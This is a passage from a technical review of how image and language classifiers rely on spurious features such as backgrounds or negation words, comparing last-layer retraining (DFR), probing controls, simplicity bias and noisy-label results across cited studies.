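| Waterbirds | Water means waterbird, land means landbird | 95% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | Nobody is blond | 85% | 94.8% |
| MultiNLI | A negation word means contradiction, otherwise entailment | 38% | 82.5% |

About 93% of the MultiNLI pairs have no negation word in the second sentence, so the network has to learn how the two sentences are related to lower its loss. On CelebA, gender cannot separate the 22,880 blond women from the 71,629 women who are not blond, even after the researchers remove the blond men. Of the three datasets, only Waterbirds without its minority images has a spurious feature that predicts every label, and it is also the one where pretraining had already supplied the core feature.

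This fits Zhang and Bottou's argument that training builds up a feature to the extent that it improves performance on the training task. It does not prove the argument, because the three data sets also differ in size and in how closely they resemble the pretraining data. But it suggests that a network can learn the core feature even from a badly biased data set, as long as the spurious feature leaves enough of the labels unexplained.

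### Random weights and different kinds of pretraining

Training a network from random weights on the biased data removes any contribution from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 and compared it with four other ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, one with class labels and three with self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). They trained all five on the biased data, then gave each a new head.

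The network that started from random weights did much worse than the others on Waterbirds and the satellite images. It was also the worst on CelebA, but by much less. CelebA has over thirty times as many training images as Waterbirds, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the failure on Waterbirds. But the satellite set has about 77,000 images, so dataset size is not the whole explanation. Starting from ImageNet made a large difference on the satellite images, so pretraining can help even when the pretraining images look different from the target images.

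Pretraining with labels worked best overall, but the self-supervised methods came close, so a network can learn useful core features from photographs without labels. This weakens the objection about overlap a little, because pretraining helps even without species names as labels. It does not remove the objection, because the self-supervised networks trained on the same photographs.

For BERT-Base on MultiNLI, it is possible to compare each source of features alone with the two together:

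| BERT-Base | Core feature, worst-group accuracy with a new head | Negation word, worst-group accuracy with a new head |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, then MultiNLI | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| Pretraining only | 37.4% | 69.9% |
| Pretraining, then MultiNLI | 73.8% | 83.6% |

Neither pretraining nor the biased data is nearly enough alone, so it makes little sense to ask which of them the core feature came from. Pretraining apparently gives the network the knowledge of English it needs to learn the task from the biased data. A second version, pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages, reached 72%, so being pretrained at all mattered far more than which text was used.

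The first row also resembles the third view's prediction. The network that started from random weights learned to represent the negation word almost perfectly and the relation between the sentences poorly. But gradient starvation is not necessarily the cause. Detecting one of four words is easy, and 206,175 sentence pairs may be too few to learn enough English from scratch. The network's average accuracy was only 59.1%, so it had not learned to classify ordinary pairs well either.

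### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to the features

Izmailov and colleagues then tested many architectures and kinds of pretraining. They trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on the satellite images and 40 on the X-rays, and compared each network's average accuracy with its worst-group accuracy.

With the original heads, average accuracy did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. Many of the Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their average. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 with an average of 95.45% had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, while a ConvNext XLarge had a higher average, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy. With new heads, the relation between the two was nearly linear on both data sets and on the satellite images, and the networks with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

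The same pattern holds on MultiNLI, though with only four networks. From BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large, average accuracy rises from 82.3% to 90.2%, and worst-group accuracy with a new head rises from 73.8% to 84.8%. That is about 1.4 points of worst-group accuracy for each point of average accuracy, and the two networks in between fall close to the line connecting these endpoints.

We would expect some relation like this, because the background alone gives 95% accuracy on Waterbirds, and a network can do better only by recognising some birds on the wrong background. The cause is also unclear, because the networks differ in size, architecture and pretraining data at once.

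One comparison suggests that pretraining matters more than the type of architecture. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, and reached 89.3% on Waterbirds with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% with a ConvNext, a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ordinary ImageNet. Across all their networks, they found no qualitative difference between the two types.

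The chest X-ray results did not follow the line. New heads often did no better than the original ones, and with the researchers' usual network the worst-group score rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%. This score is the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The data included no healthy patients with a chest drain, so the researchers could not build a balanced set and instead fitted the head to all the validation images. The original head may already have weighted the features about as well as it could.

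### Newer vision networks

CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, a much broader source than ImageNet. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both models on Waterbirds and on their own data set, where the task is to classify people's gender and the spurious feature is the background. In the training images, background and gender nearly always match, with, for example, 95% of the women in kitchens or 95% of the men on building sites. They compared an ordinary head on the frozen extractor, DFR, and their own method, which retrains the extractor to produce the same vector for an object on any background.

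| Worst-group accuracy | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary head on the biased data | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Waterbirds, retrained extractor | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Gender, ordinary head on the biased data | 23.4% | 32.3% |
| Gender, DFR | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Gender, retrained extractor | 75.7% | 75.8% |

On Waterbirds, the 2022 findings still hold. DFR reaches just over 90%, and retraining the extractor adds only about one point. The first row also shows that the fault can arise in the head alone. These extractors had never been trained on Waterbirds, yet an ordinary head fitted to its biased images did about as badly as the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues had trained end to end on the same images.

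The gender task gives the first view less support. DFR scores more than twice as high as the ordinary head, but four to nine points below the retrained extractor. A control network, trained with ordinary labels on the same composite images as the new method, also beat DFR, scoring 73.8% and 76.2%. The retrained extractor and the control had both trained on many extra images of cut-out people against random backgrounds, so more data on the core feature may explain their higher scores. Whatever the reason, changing the extractor improved results more than training a new head alone. With only one DFR score for each network and task, these results do not repeat the before-and-after comparison, so they cannot show how much a newer network gains from the biased data.

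Zaazou and Thomas also tested whether an image's vector separates into a part for the object and a part for the background. They made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto backgrounds, and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors of its two parts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82, a network trained on ImageNet labels 0.72, and DINOv2, a newer self-supervised network, 0.66. All four networks have similar architectures.

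Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conjectured that diverse pretraining makes object and background contribute separately. The high scores of CLIP and SigLIP 2 fit this, but DINOv2, which was also trained on a large and varied collection, scored lowest. The measure also has a weakness, because CLIP-like networks place all natural images within a narrow cone of directions, as Zaazou and Thomas note. When vectors all point roughly the same way, each will resemble the sum of others, whether or not the network separates object from background.

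The newer networks also differ greatly from one another. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) tests networks on Spawrious, another data set with misleading backgrounds, using only one training image per class. With real images chosen at random, accuracy was 68.1% for DINOv2, 46.2% for CLIP, and about 33% for EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. These results depend on which images were chosen as well as on the quality of the features, but the gaps are too large to treat all modern pretraining as equivalent.

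### Facts that appear in few or many contexts

It is hard to vary the diversity of a large pretraining collection alone. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) varies diversity alone in a smaller setting, using very small language models and artificial text. The text contains 100 facts, each a pair of tokens that belong together, as "France" and "Paris" might. Each of ten templates generates sequences of 50 tokens, mostly filler that follows its own statistical pattern, with two places reserved for the fact.

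The researchers varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine. Every fact and every template appeared about equally often at all levels of diversity, so only the combinations of fact and template changed. They gave each model the first half of a sequence, which contained the first token of a fact, and checked whether it produced the correct second token when completing the sequence. Some tests used combinations from training, and others used a familiar fact in a template where it had never appeared.

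All the models eventually performed perfectly on familiar combinations. On new ones, performance depended on how the templates differed. When the fact always occupied the same two places, low diversity only delayed learning somewhat. When the places varied between templates, models trained at low diversity often failed to recall the fact, and longer training did not fix this. High-diversity models learned more slowly. An intermediate level was best after 3,000 training steps, but the high-diversity models had caught up by 16,000.

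To find out whether the fault lay in the features, Behnia and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the counterpart of a classifier's head. They did this in three ways:

- They froze the body of a model trained with one template per fact and fitted a new output layer on data with nine templates per fact. Performance on new combinations barely improved.
- They froze the body of a model trained with nine templates per fact and fitted a new output layer on data with only one. The model performed perfectly on new combinations.
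- They started from the same high-diversity body but let it go on training along with the output layer on the low-diversity data. Performance fell.

In the first result, unlike with DFR on Waterbirds, good data for the last layer could not make up for a body trained on too few combinations. All the models had the same capacity, and a solution that works on every combination also minimises the loss on the low-diversity data, so the better solution was available but training did not find it. The task-diversity theorem describes a similar situation, in which an extractor can fit all its source tasks without learning what a new task needs.

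The researchers then copied parts of a high-diversity model into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest with one template per fact. The table gives accuracy on new combinations after 10,000 of the 30,000 training steps. Input embeddings are the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any other processing, and attention patterns determine which earlier tokens it uses at each position.

| Copied parts | Correct fact | Fact and filler tokens in the right places |
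|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 54.5% |
| Output layer | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Input embeddings | 5.4% | 99.4% |
| Attention patterns and output layer | 83.5% | 99.1% |
| Input embeddings and output layer | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| All three | 96.3% | 99.9% |

With good input embeddings, the model learned where a fact belongs, but it also needed a good output layer to learn which fact to produce. A good output layer alone sped up learning but had not fixed the failure by the end of training. The problem was therefore not confined to either the output layer or the body, and the model needed to learn the output layer and the features together.

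Unlike the image benchmarks, this experiment has no competing feature for the output layer to rely on. A template does not reveal the answer, because about ten facts share each template even at the lowest diversity. The model must always use the first token of the fact, and it fails to learn how to use that token in a new setting. The lack of a competing feature may be why a head fitted to low-diversity data worked so well on good features. On Waterbirds, CLIP's features were good enough for DFR, but an ordinary head fitted to the biased data still relied on the background.

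The models were also tiny, with four layers and vectors of 32 entries, compared with 2,048 in a ResNet-50. A longer vector has more room for features that the training task does not need. Behnia and colleagues repeated the diversity experiments with one-layer and ten-layer models. The deeper models learned faster, but they still failed to recall facts in new templates at the lowest diversity. All of the models started from random weights, so no earlier training could supply what the narrow data left out, whereas the networks trained on Waterbirds had been pretrained on ImageNet, which did supply it.

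## What the accuracy of a retrained head does and does not show

Most of the evidence about what an extractor has learned comes from one measurement, the worst-group accuracy of a new head. People tend to read a high score as support for four different claims:

1. The vector contains information about the core feature.
2. A linear classifier can recover that information.
3. The original network used it.
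4. The new head relies on it alone.

A high score on new images shows that the vector contains information that predicts the label in every group, and that a linear head can recover it. We learn little from the presence of this information alone, because the image itself contains everything needed to recognise the bird, and a flexible enough classifier could work from the pixels. The result is interesting mainly because a linear head can do little computation of its own. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated benchmarks, sums up the research on such classifiers, known as probes, by saying that their accuracy is meaningful only in comparison with a control.

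A retrained head's accuracy does not show that the original network used the core feature. In the toy version of Waterbirds, a head with weights (0, 1) ignores the bird, but a new head on the same vectors could classify every image correctly. Researchers have to test the original head to learn what it did, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds on grey backgrounds.

High worst-group accuracy shows only that the background rarely outweighs the bird on the images tested, not that the new head ignores the background. The toy head with weights (2, 0.5) classifies every image correctly, but flipping the background still changes its score by 1, compared with 4 for flipping the bird. A head with weights (2, 1.5) is also perfect on the toy data. But if a new image showed a waterbird on a land background twice as strong, its score would be 2 − 3 = −1, and this head would misclassify it as a landbird.

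A low score is also ambiguous. On MultiNLI, for example, BERT may have held the information in a form that a linear head could not use.

### How a head can learn the task from the held-out images

A new head may learn the task from the held-out examples even if the extractor never learned it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also had to check for this.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed this happening in a control experiment. Their images had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom picture determined the label. They trained a network from random weights on the top halves alone, so it had no reason to learn anything about the bottom halves. Then they fitted a new head to balanced images with both halves. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The new head scored 92.5% when the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, 92.1% when it showed a coat or a dress, and 61.4%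 when it showed a car or a truck.

A new head can therefore score 92% on coats and dresses even if the extractor hasn't learned about clothes. The researchers compared these control scores with the scores of networks trained on both halves. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the new head reached 99% on 7s and 9s, so training on both halves had helped there. On the clothes and the vehicles, it did about as well as the control. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, it beat the control on all three.

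### Four controls

A retrained head can score far above chance even if training taught the network nothing, so the most basic comparison is with an extractor that has random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew large letters made of small copies of another letter and fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of untrained networks. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image network, the classifiers identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where guessing gives 4.3%. With a ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews other studies in which a good deal of information could be decoded from random features.

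Language researchers have tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They wanted probes that do well on the real task and badly on this one. In their test on parts of speech, linear probes came closer to this than deeper probes with similar accuracy on the real task. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on such a random task fell substantially when the probe's input vectors came from a randomly initialised language model, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best solution to a random task is pure memorisation, which makes the task a poor stand-in for a real one.

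Pictures do not repeat as words do, so a simpler control, shuffling the labels between examples, suits them better. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes fitted to shuffled labels on a parity task stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50% accuracy, while probes fitted to the true labels scored at least 99.97%. This shows that memorising does not help on new examples. The control cannot show whether a head learned the task from the held-out set, because shuffling leaves no task to learn.

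The second control is the one that Izmailov and colleagues used, a pretrained extractor that has never trained on the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues report worst-group accuracy with a new head for three versions of a ResNet-50:

| Training of the extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Biased data only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

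The two scores in the last row are similar but have different explanations. On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining alone is again almost enough to reach the score. On CelebA, training on the biased data raised the score by fifteen points, and the network without pretraining came close to the best result. The comparison still needs an untrained extractor with random weights, because the head may account for part of the 85.0%.

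The size of the held-out set matters as well. Suppose two equally common classes have average vectors 4 units apart, and every entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible head is right 97.7% of the time. A head that has to estimate the two averages from held-out examples does worse, because it also picks up chance differences in the entries. Its expected accuracy is roughly:

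| Held-out examples | Vector with 10 entries | Vector with 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 72% |
| 500 | 98% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 97% |

The classes are equally separable in every cell, so a low score from a few examples does not prove that a feature is missing. If the score keeps rising as the held-out set grows, the head still has a lot to learn, so it is harder to credit the final score to the extractor. Testing held-out sets of several sizes shows whether the score is still rising, but Kirichenko and colleagues did so only in their experiment with ImageNet backgrounds.

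Researchers can also remove the spurious part of the input to test what the original head does with the core feature, but the blank area can itself act as a cue. In the paired images, a blacked-out top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A network that relies on the top half may then predict the class associated with 1, and so appear to have learned nothing about the bottom half. Replacing the top half with one from another image avoids this problem.

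### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether the new head stops using the spurious feature. They applied DFR to Waterbirds and to ISIC Skin, which contains photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant images. To create the missing group, the researchers pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They therefore trained the new head for ISIC Skin on 60 images per group.

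| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

On Waterbirds, the network is still more accurate on both kinds of bird after DFR when the background matches. The gap is about four points for landbirds and under three for waterbirds, compared with 13 and 24 before DFR. The new head probably still relies a little on the background.

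The medical results are harder to interpret. Le and colleagues report that accuracy in the worst group rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before DFR. After DFR, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%. It is also doubtful that the patches caused the original errors. A network that took a patch as a sign of a benign lesion should do worse on malignant lesions with patches than on those without, but the standard network did equally badly on both. The training set has 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones, which may explain most of the low accuracy on malignant lesions.

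After DFR, accuracy was 13 points higher on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones. All the patched malignant images in the held-out set had pasted patches, so the head could have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer. If so, it learned a new spurious feature from the data that was meant to stop it relying on the old one.

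Le and colleagues based their own conclusion mainly on heat maps of the regions that contribute to the prediction in ISIC images of benign lesions with patches. DFR shifted the emphasis towards the lesion, but in some images the patch still contributed. They then looked at individual neurons, each supplying one entry of the vector. Some responded only to the lesion, and others to the patch or other irrelevant areas. A third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these.

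DFR also set 96% of the head's weights to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds. The researchers think this shows that it removes many irrelevant features, but DFR's penalty on the absolute values of the weights also removes redundant ones. They warn that the ISIC findings may not extend to other data and that the heat maps may be inaccurate. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, as is common, a strong response to the patch would make an unchanged response to the lesion look weak.

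### Separating a mixture

A linear head can sometimes isolate the core feature even when individual neurons respond to both features. Suppose one entry of the vector is c + s, where c is the core signal and s the spurious one, and another entry is c + 0.5s. Twice the second entry minus the first is exactly c. However, this combination is noisier than either entry. If each entry has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the combination has a standard deviation of about 2.2. DFR's penalty on large weights also discourages such combinations.

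Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried to remove the background from such mixtures. They knew the background of every Waterbirds image and had an outline of the bird in every training image. They used pretrained feature extractors that had not been trained on Waterbirds, and fitted the heads to the biased training images.

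They first measured how strongly each entry responded to pixels inside and outside the bird, and kept only the entries that responded most to the bird. This improved the results slightly with a ResNet-50 but made them worse with DINOv2, probably because few of its entries responded only to the bird or only to the background.

They then trained a linear autoencoder, which converts a vector into a new code and then reconstructs the vector from that code. They trained one part of the code to predict the bird and another to predict the background, while the rest held whatever else the reconstruction needed. A penalty kept the first two parts independent. For this step, they repeated minority images until all groups were equally common. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the ResNet-50.

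| What the head worked from | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole vector | 60.2% |
| 100 entries that respond most to the bird | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the new code | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7% |
| Whole vector, head fitted to images with balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

The background was hard to remove even with full knowledge of it, and deleting entries from the vector was not enough. But the better results came from a linear transformation, and a linear head on the transformed vector is equivalent to some linear head on the original one, so the gain from 60.2% to 81.7% required no new information from the extractor. Ordinary fitting on the biased images had failed to find a better head that was possible with the original features. This supports the view that the problem is in the head.

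The 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound applies only to heads fitted in the same way, without a penalty on the weights. With a penalty, DFR reached 88.7% on the ImageNet features of the same architecture.

DFR also does not need to remove background information from the feature vector, because the new head only has to give that information little weight. Izmailov and colleagues could predict the background from the features of one ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%.

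### Average pooling

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing to one step in convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each a grid of activations for different places in the image. Average pooling then turns each map into a single entry of the vector by taking its mean:

hⱼ = (1/P) · Σ Aⱼ(p)

where Aⱼ(p) is the activation of map j at place p, and P is the number of places. If a map responds to the bird in one place and to water in another, its entry combines the two before the head receives it.

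To measure the effect on predictions, Chew and Wang used paired images with a digit as the spurious half and a photograph from one of ten classes as the core half. They replaced one half with that of another image and added up the absolute changes in the network's output. If E_core and E_spu are the changes from replacing the core and spurious halves, the core's share is

E_core / (E_core + E_spu)

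averaged over images. In a network with standard training, the shares for whole feature maps were around 50%, but at single places within a map they were often close to 0% or 100%. The two features were thus still apart in space until pooling merged them.

Chew and Wang's alternative, deep attention reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain mean with a weighted sum, Σ aⱼ(p)·Aⱼ(p). A small attention module computes the weights aⱼ(p) from each image's feature maps, so the weights can change with the position of the core feature. They freeze the convolutional layers and train this module and a new head together on 1,000 balanced images.

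| Network | Core's share of the effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra layer in the head | 83.0% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |

After DFR, the digit still accounted for 18% of the effect, compared with about 4% in the network trained without the correlation. This is more direct evidence than heat maps that a retrained head can keep using a spurious feature.

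DAR also improved accuracy on minority images. Chew and Wang compared the methods on six data sets, using a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. SpuCo-Animals, like Spawrious, has misleading backgrounds, and UrbanCars has both misleading backgrounds and misleading objects.

| Data set | Standard training | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired images | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
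| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The gains over DFR range from 1.2 to 4.0 points, and on CelebA the gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Lower reliance on the spurious feature did not guarantee high accuracy. On the paired images, DAR depended on the photograph almost as much as the network trained without the correlation, but it got 21% of the minority images wrong, presumably because its features for the photographs were not good enough.

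An attention module can learn more from the balanced images than a linear head can, so some of the gain might come from learning the task itself. Chew and Wang checked this on SpuCo-Animals. Retraining the last convolutional layer together with the head involved many more weights than DAR but helped less. If their explanation is right, attention should also be useless when the two features occupy the same pixels, and DAR did perform about as well as DFR on digits whose colour was the spurious feature.

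### A bird term and a background term

Defenders of the first view can accept most of this. For the head to be the main fault, a new head only has to remove most of the error, not predict perfectly or ignore the background entirely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR reduced the worst-group error on Waterbirds from 25.1% to 7.1%. A network they trained on images with no correlation between bird and background had an error of 8.1%. The errors that remain after DFR may therefore have little to do with the bias.

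Defenders can also point out that on Waterbirds, the scores for the bird and the background roughly add up to the score for the full image. Kirichenko and colleagues call this logit additivity. A logit is the score for a class before the network converts it into a probability. Both the bird and background scores correlated with the full image's score, the bird score more strongly, so the original network did use the core feature.

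Additivity would also make mixed neurons less of a problem. Suppose the vector itself is the sum of a bird part u and a background part v. A head with weights w then gives the score w·u + w·v. A new head can shrink the second term and keep the first if u and v vary in different directions. A neuron that responds to the lesion when there is no patch, but to the patch when there is one, would not be additive. Changing the weight on that neuron could not restore its response to the lesion in images with a patch.

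The scores from one head can be additive even if the vectors are not, so the Waterbirds result supports this argument but does not prove it. Zaazou and Thomas compared the vectors directly and found only a moderate match for a network trained on ImageNet labels. Waterbirds is also an unusually easy case because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, whereas nobody can photograph the hair in CelebA without the person.

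A linear head can separate two features even when they share the same pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on coloured digits in five classes. With a 95% correlation between colour and class, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When the correlation was total, the new head raised it from 0% to 77.3%, still 17 points below the network trained without the correlation. Even 77.3% may overstate what the extractor had learned, since a head can learn a good deal about digits from the held-out images.

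## Cases in which the needed feature is missing

A perfect correlation, like the one between colour and class in the coloured digits, is the simplest cause of a missing feature. Label noise, gaps in pretraining, and a core feature that is hard to compute can have a similar effect.

### A digit above a car or a truck

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known example of total correlation. Its images, like those Yunis used later, combine a handwritten digit with a vehicle. A 0 in the top half always goes with a car in the bottom half, and a 1 with a truck. Later researchers call such images Dominoes.

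To find out which half of an image a network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. They tested four architectures, including ResNet-50, all of which classified the unaltered images perfectly. Replacing the digits reduced their predictions to guessing. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the vehicles were replaced, and the distribution of the scores hardly changed. A network trained on the vehicle halves alone reached 95.4%, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

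Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. If all the positive examples have a high value and all the negative ones a low value, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five separate bands, the boundary needs four. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data built from such features and found that the networks used only the simplest one, even when the data also contained 249 complex features.

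In another of these experiments, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100%. This goes further than Zhang and Bottou's argument that training drops features that add nothing to performance on the training task, because here the complex features would have added five points. But the networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the simple feature, leaving little error for the complex features to correct.

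Averaging several independently trained networks did not help, because each used the same simple feature. So changing the random seed does not always produce new features, although it did for Zhang and Bottou on ImageNet. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs slightly altered to mislead it, did not make it learn the complex features either.

The image experiments tested only the networks' predictions, so they cannot show whether the extractors had learned anything about vehicles. A theorem in the same paper concerns the extractor in a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple input, one input that needs a more complex boundary, and many inputs of pure noise. After training, the hidden layer's weights on the complex input have hardly moved from their random starting values. The weights on the simple input are larger by a factor of roughly √d,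 where d is the number of inputs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

### One exception in a hundred

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the extractors directly, using the three versions of Dominoes from their control experiment, with digits, clothes or vehicles in the bottom half. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights on the full images, in which the top digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

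At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero, which agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks rely only on the digit. With a new head, the network clearly beat the control only on the 7s and 9s. It matched the control on the clothes and the vehicles, where the control had done well on the clothes but not on the vehicles.

The clothes are an odd case because the core feature was decodable even though training on the full images had apparently contributed little to it. Presumably the stroke and outline detectors that a network needs for digits are also enough to distinguish a coat from a dress. They are not enough to distinguish a car from a truck, so the core feature for the vehicles was missing or nearly missing.

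With 99% of the images matched, a new head came close on all three versions to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone, which the researchers took as the best possible. One mismatched image in every hundred was enough for the network to learn the difference between cars and trucks. This is roughly what gradient starvation would predict.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore see no contradiction with the earlier work, which considered only total correlation and did not refit the head. Their own claim that networks learn core features holds for all three versions at 99% correlation, but not for the vehicles at 100%.

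### Features that fall below the level of an untrained network

Training can also make a predictive feature harder to decode than it was at the start. Hermann and Lampinen found this when they trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 to classify artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They fitted linear decoders to the upper layers and compared the results with those for an untrained network.

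In one set of experiments, two of the three properties (colour, shape and texture) predicted the label perfectly. After training, one was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less decodable property harder to decode than it had been with random weights. This happened to shape, for instance, when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly.

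The researchers also tested what happens when the harder feature is the better predictor. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one based on exclusive or, where no single entry gives any information about the answer. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

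When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though using only the easy feature would lower accuracy by ten points. Decoders reliably recovered the hard feature only when the network was using it for its predictions, and nonlinear decoders did not do much better. So in this experiment, when the head made little use of a feature, the extractor usually lacked it, contrary to the first view.

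The researchers could still decode single entries of the input from the vector with about 80% accuracy, even entries in the half that the network did not need. But the vector lacked the combination of entries that makes up the hard feature. The network was small and trained on only 256 examples, and more examples might have made the hard feature easier to learn.

### Noisy labels

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label every time, apart from some labelling mistakes, while the background is wrong in 5% of the training images. This difference favours last-layer retraining, though users of the dataset seldom mention it. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied what happens when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one.

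They analyse a two-layer linear network that predicts a number y. In training, y equals the core signal plus noise with variance η_c², and the spurious input equals y plus noise with variance η_s². In testing, the spurious input is noise alone. The training loss is lowest when the network puts this share of its weight on the core signal and the rest on the spurious input:

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

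The network thus learns a mixture in which the noisier feature makes up the smaller part. A new head has to scale up the weak core signal, which also scales up the noise mixed in with it.

Suppose the core signal has variance 10 and the extractor outputs a single number, so that a new head can only rescale it. The mean squared errors on test data are then:

| Core noise η_c² | Spurious noise η_s² | Share of core signal α | Error with a new head | Lowest possible error |
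|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 10.15 | 4 |

In the second row, the new head does only somewhat better than a constant guess, which would have an error of 14.

Ye and colleagues prove two general results. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, long training followed by fitting a new head gives an error of at most (1 + η_c²/η_s²) times the lowest possible error. If the core noise is larger, the error can exceed the lowest possible by a factor of the order of η_c²/η_s². The proofs assume unlimited data and an extractor whose output has far fewer dimensions than its input. The small output matters because, if the extractor in the example above had a second output that mixed the two inputs in a different proportion, a new head could separate them exactly.

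To test the condition on images, the researchers flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds but kept the background matching the label in 95% of the training images. With 6% of labels flipped, the bird matches the label in only 94% of those images, so the background becomes the better predictor. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on this data and fitted a new head to held-out images with equally noisy labels, but tested it on images with correct labels.

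### Freeze then Train

Their remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features that the labels had no part in selecting.

1. Run the training images through the pretrained extractor and find the directions in which their vectors vary most, using principal component analysis. Keep enough of these to fill a quarter of the final vector, and freeze them.
2. Train a second copy of the extractor in the standard way to supply the other three quarters, together with a head that works from the whole vector.
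3. Freeze everything and fit a new head to held-out data.

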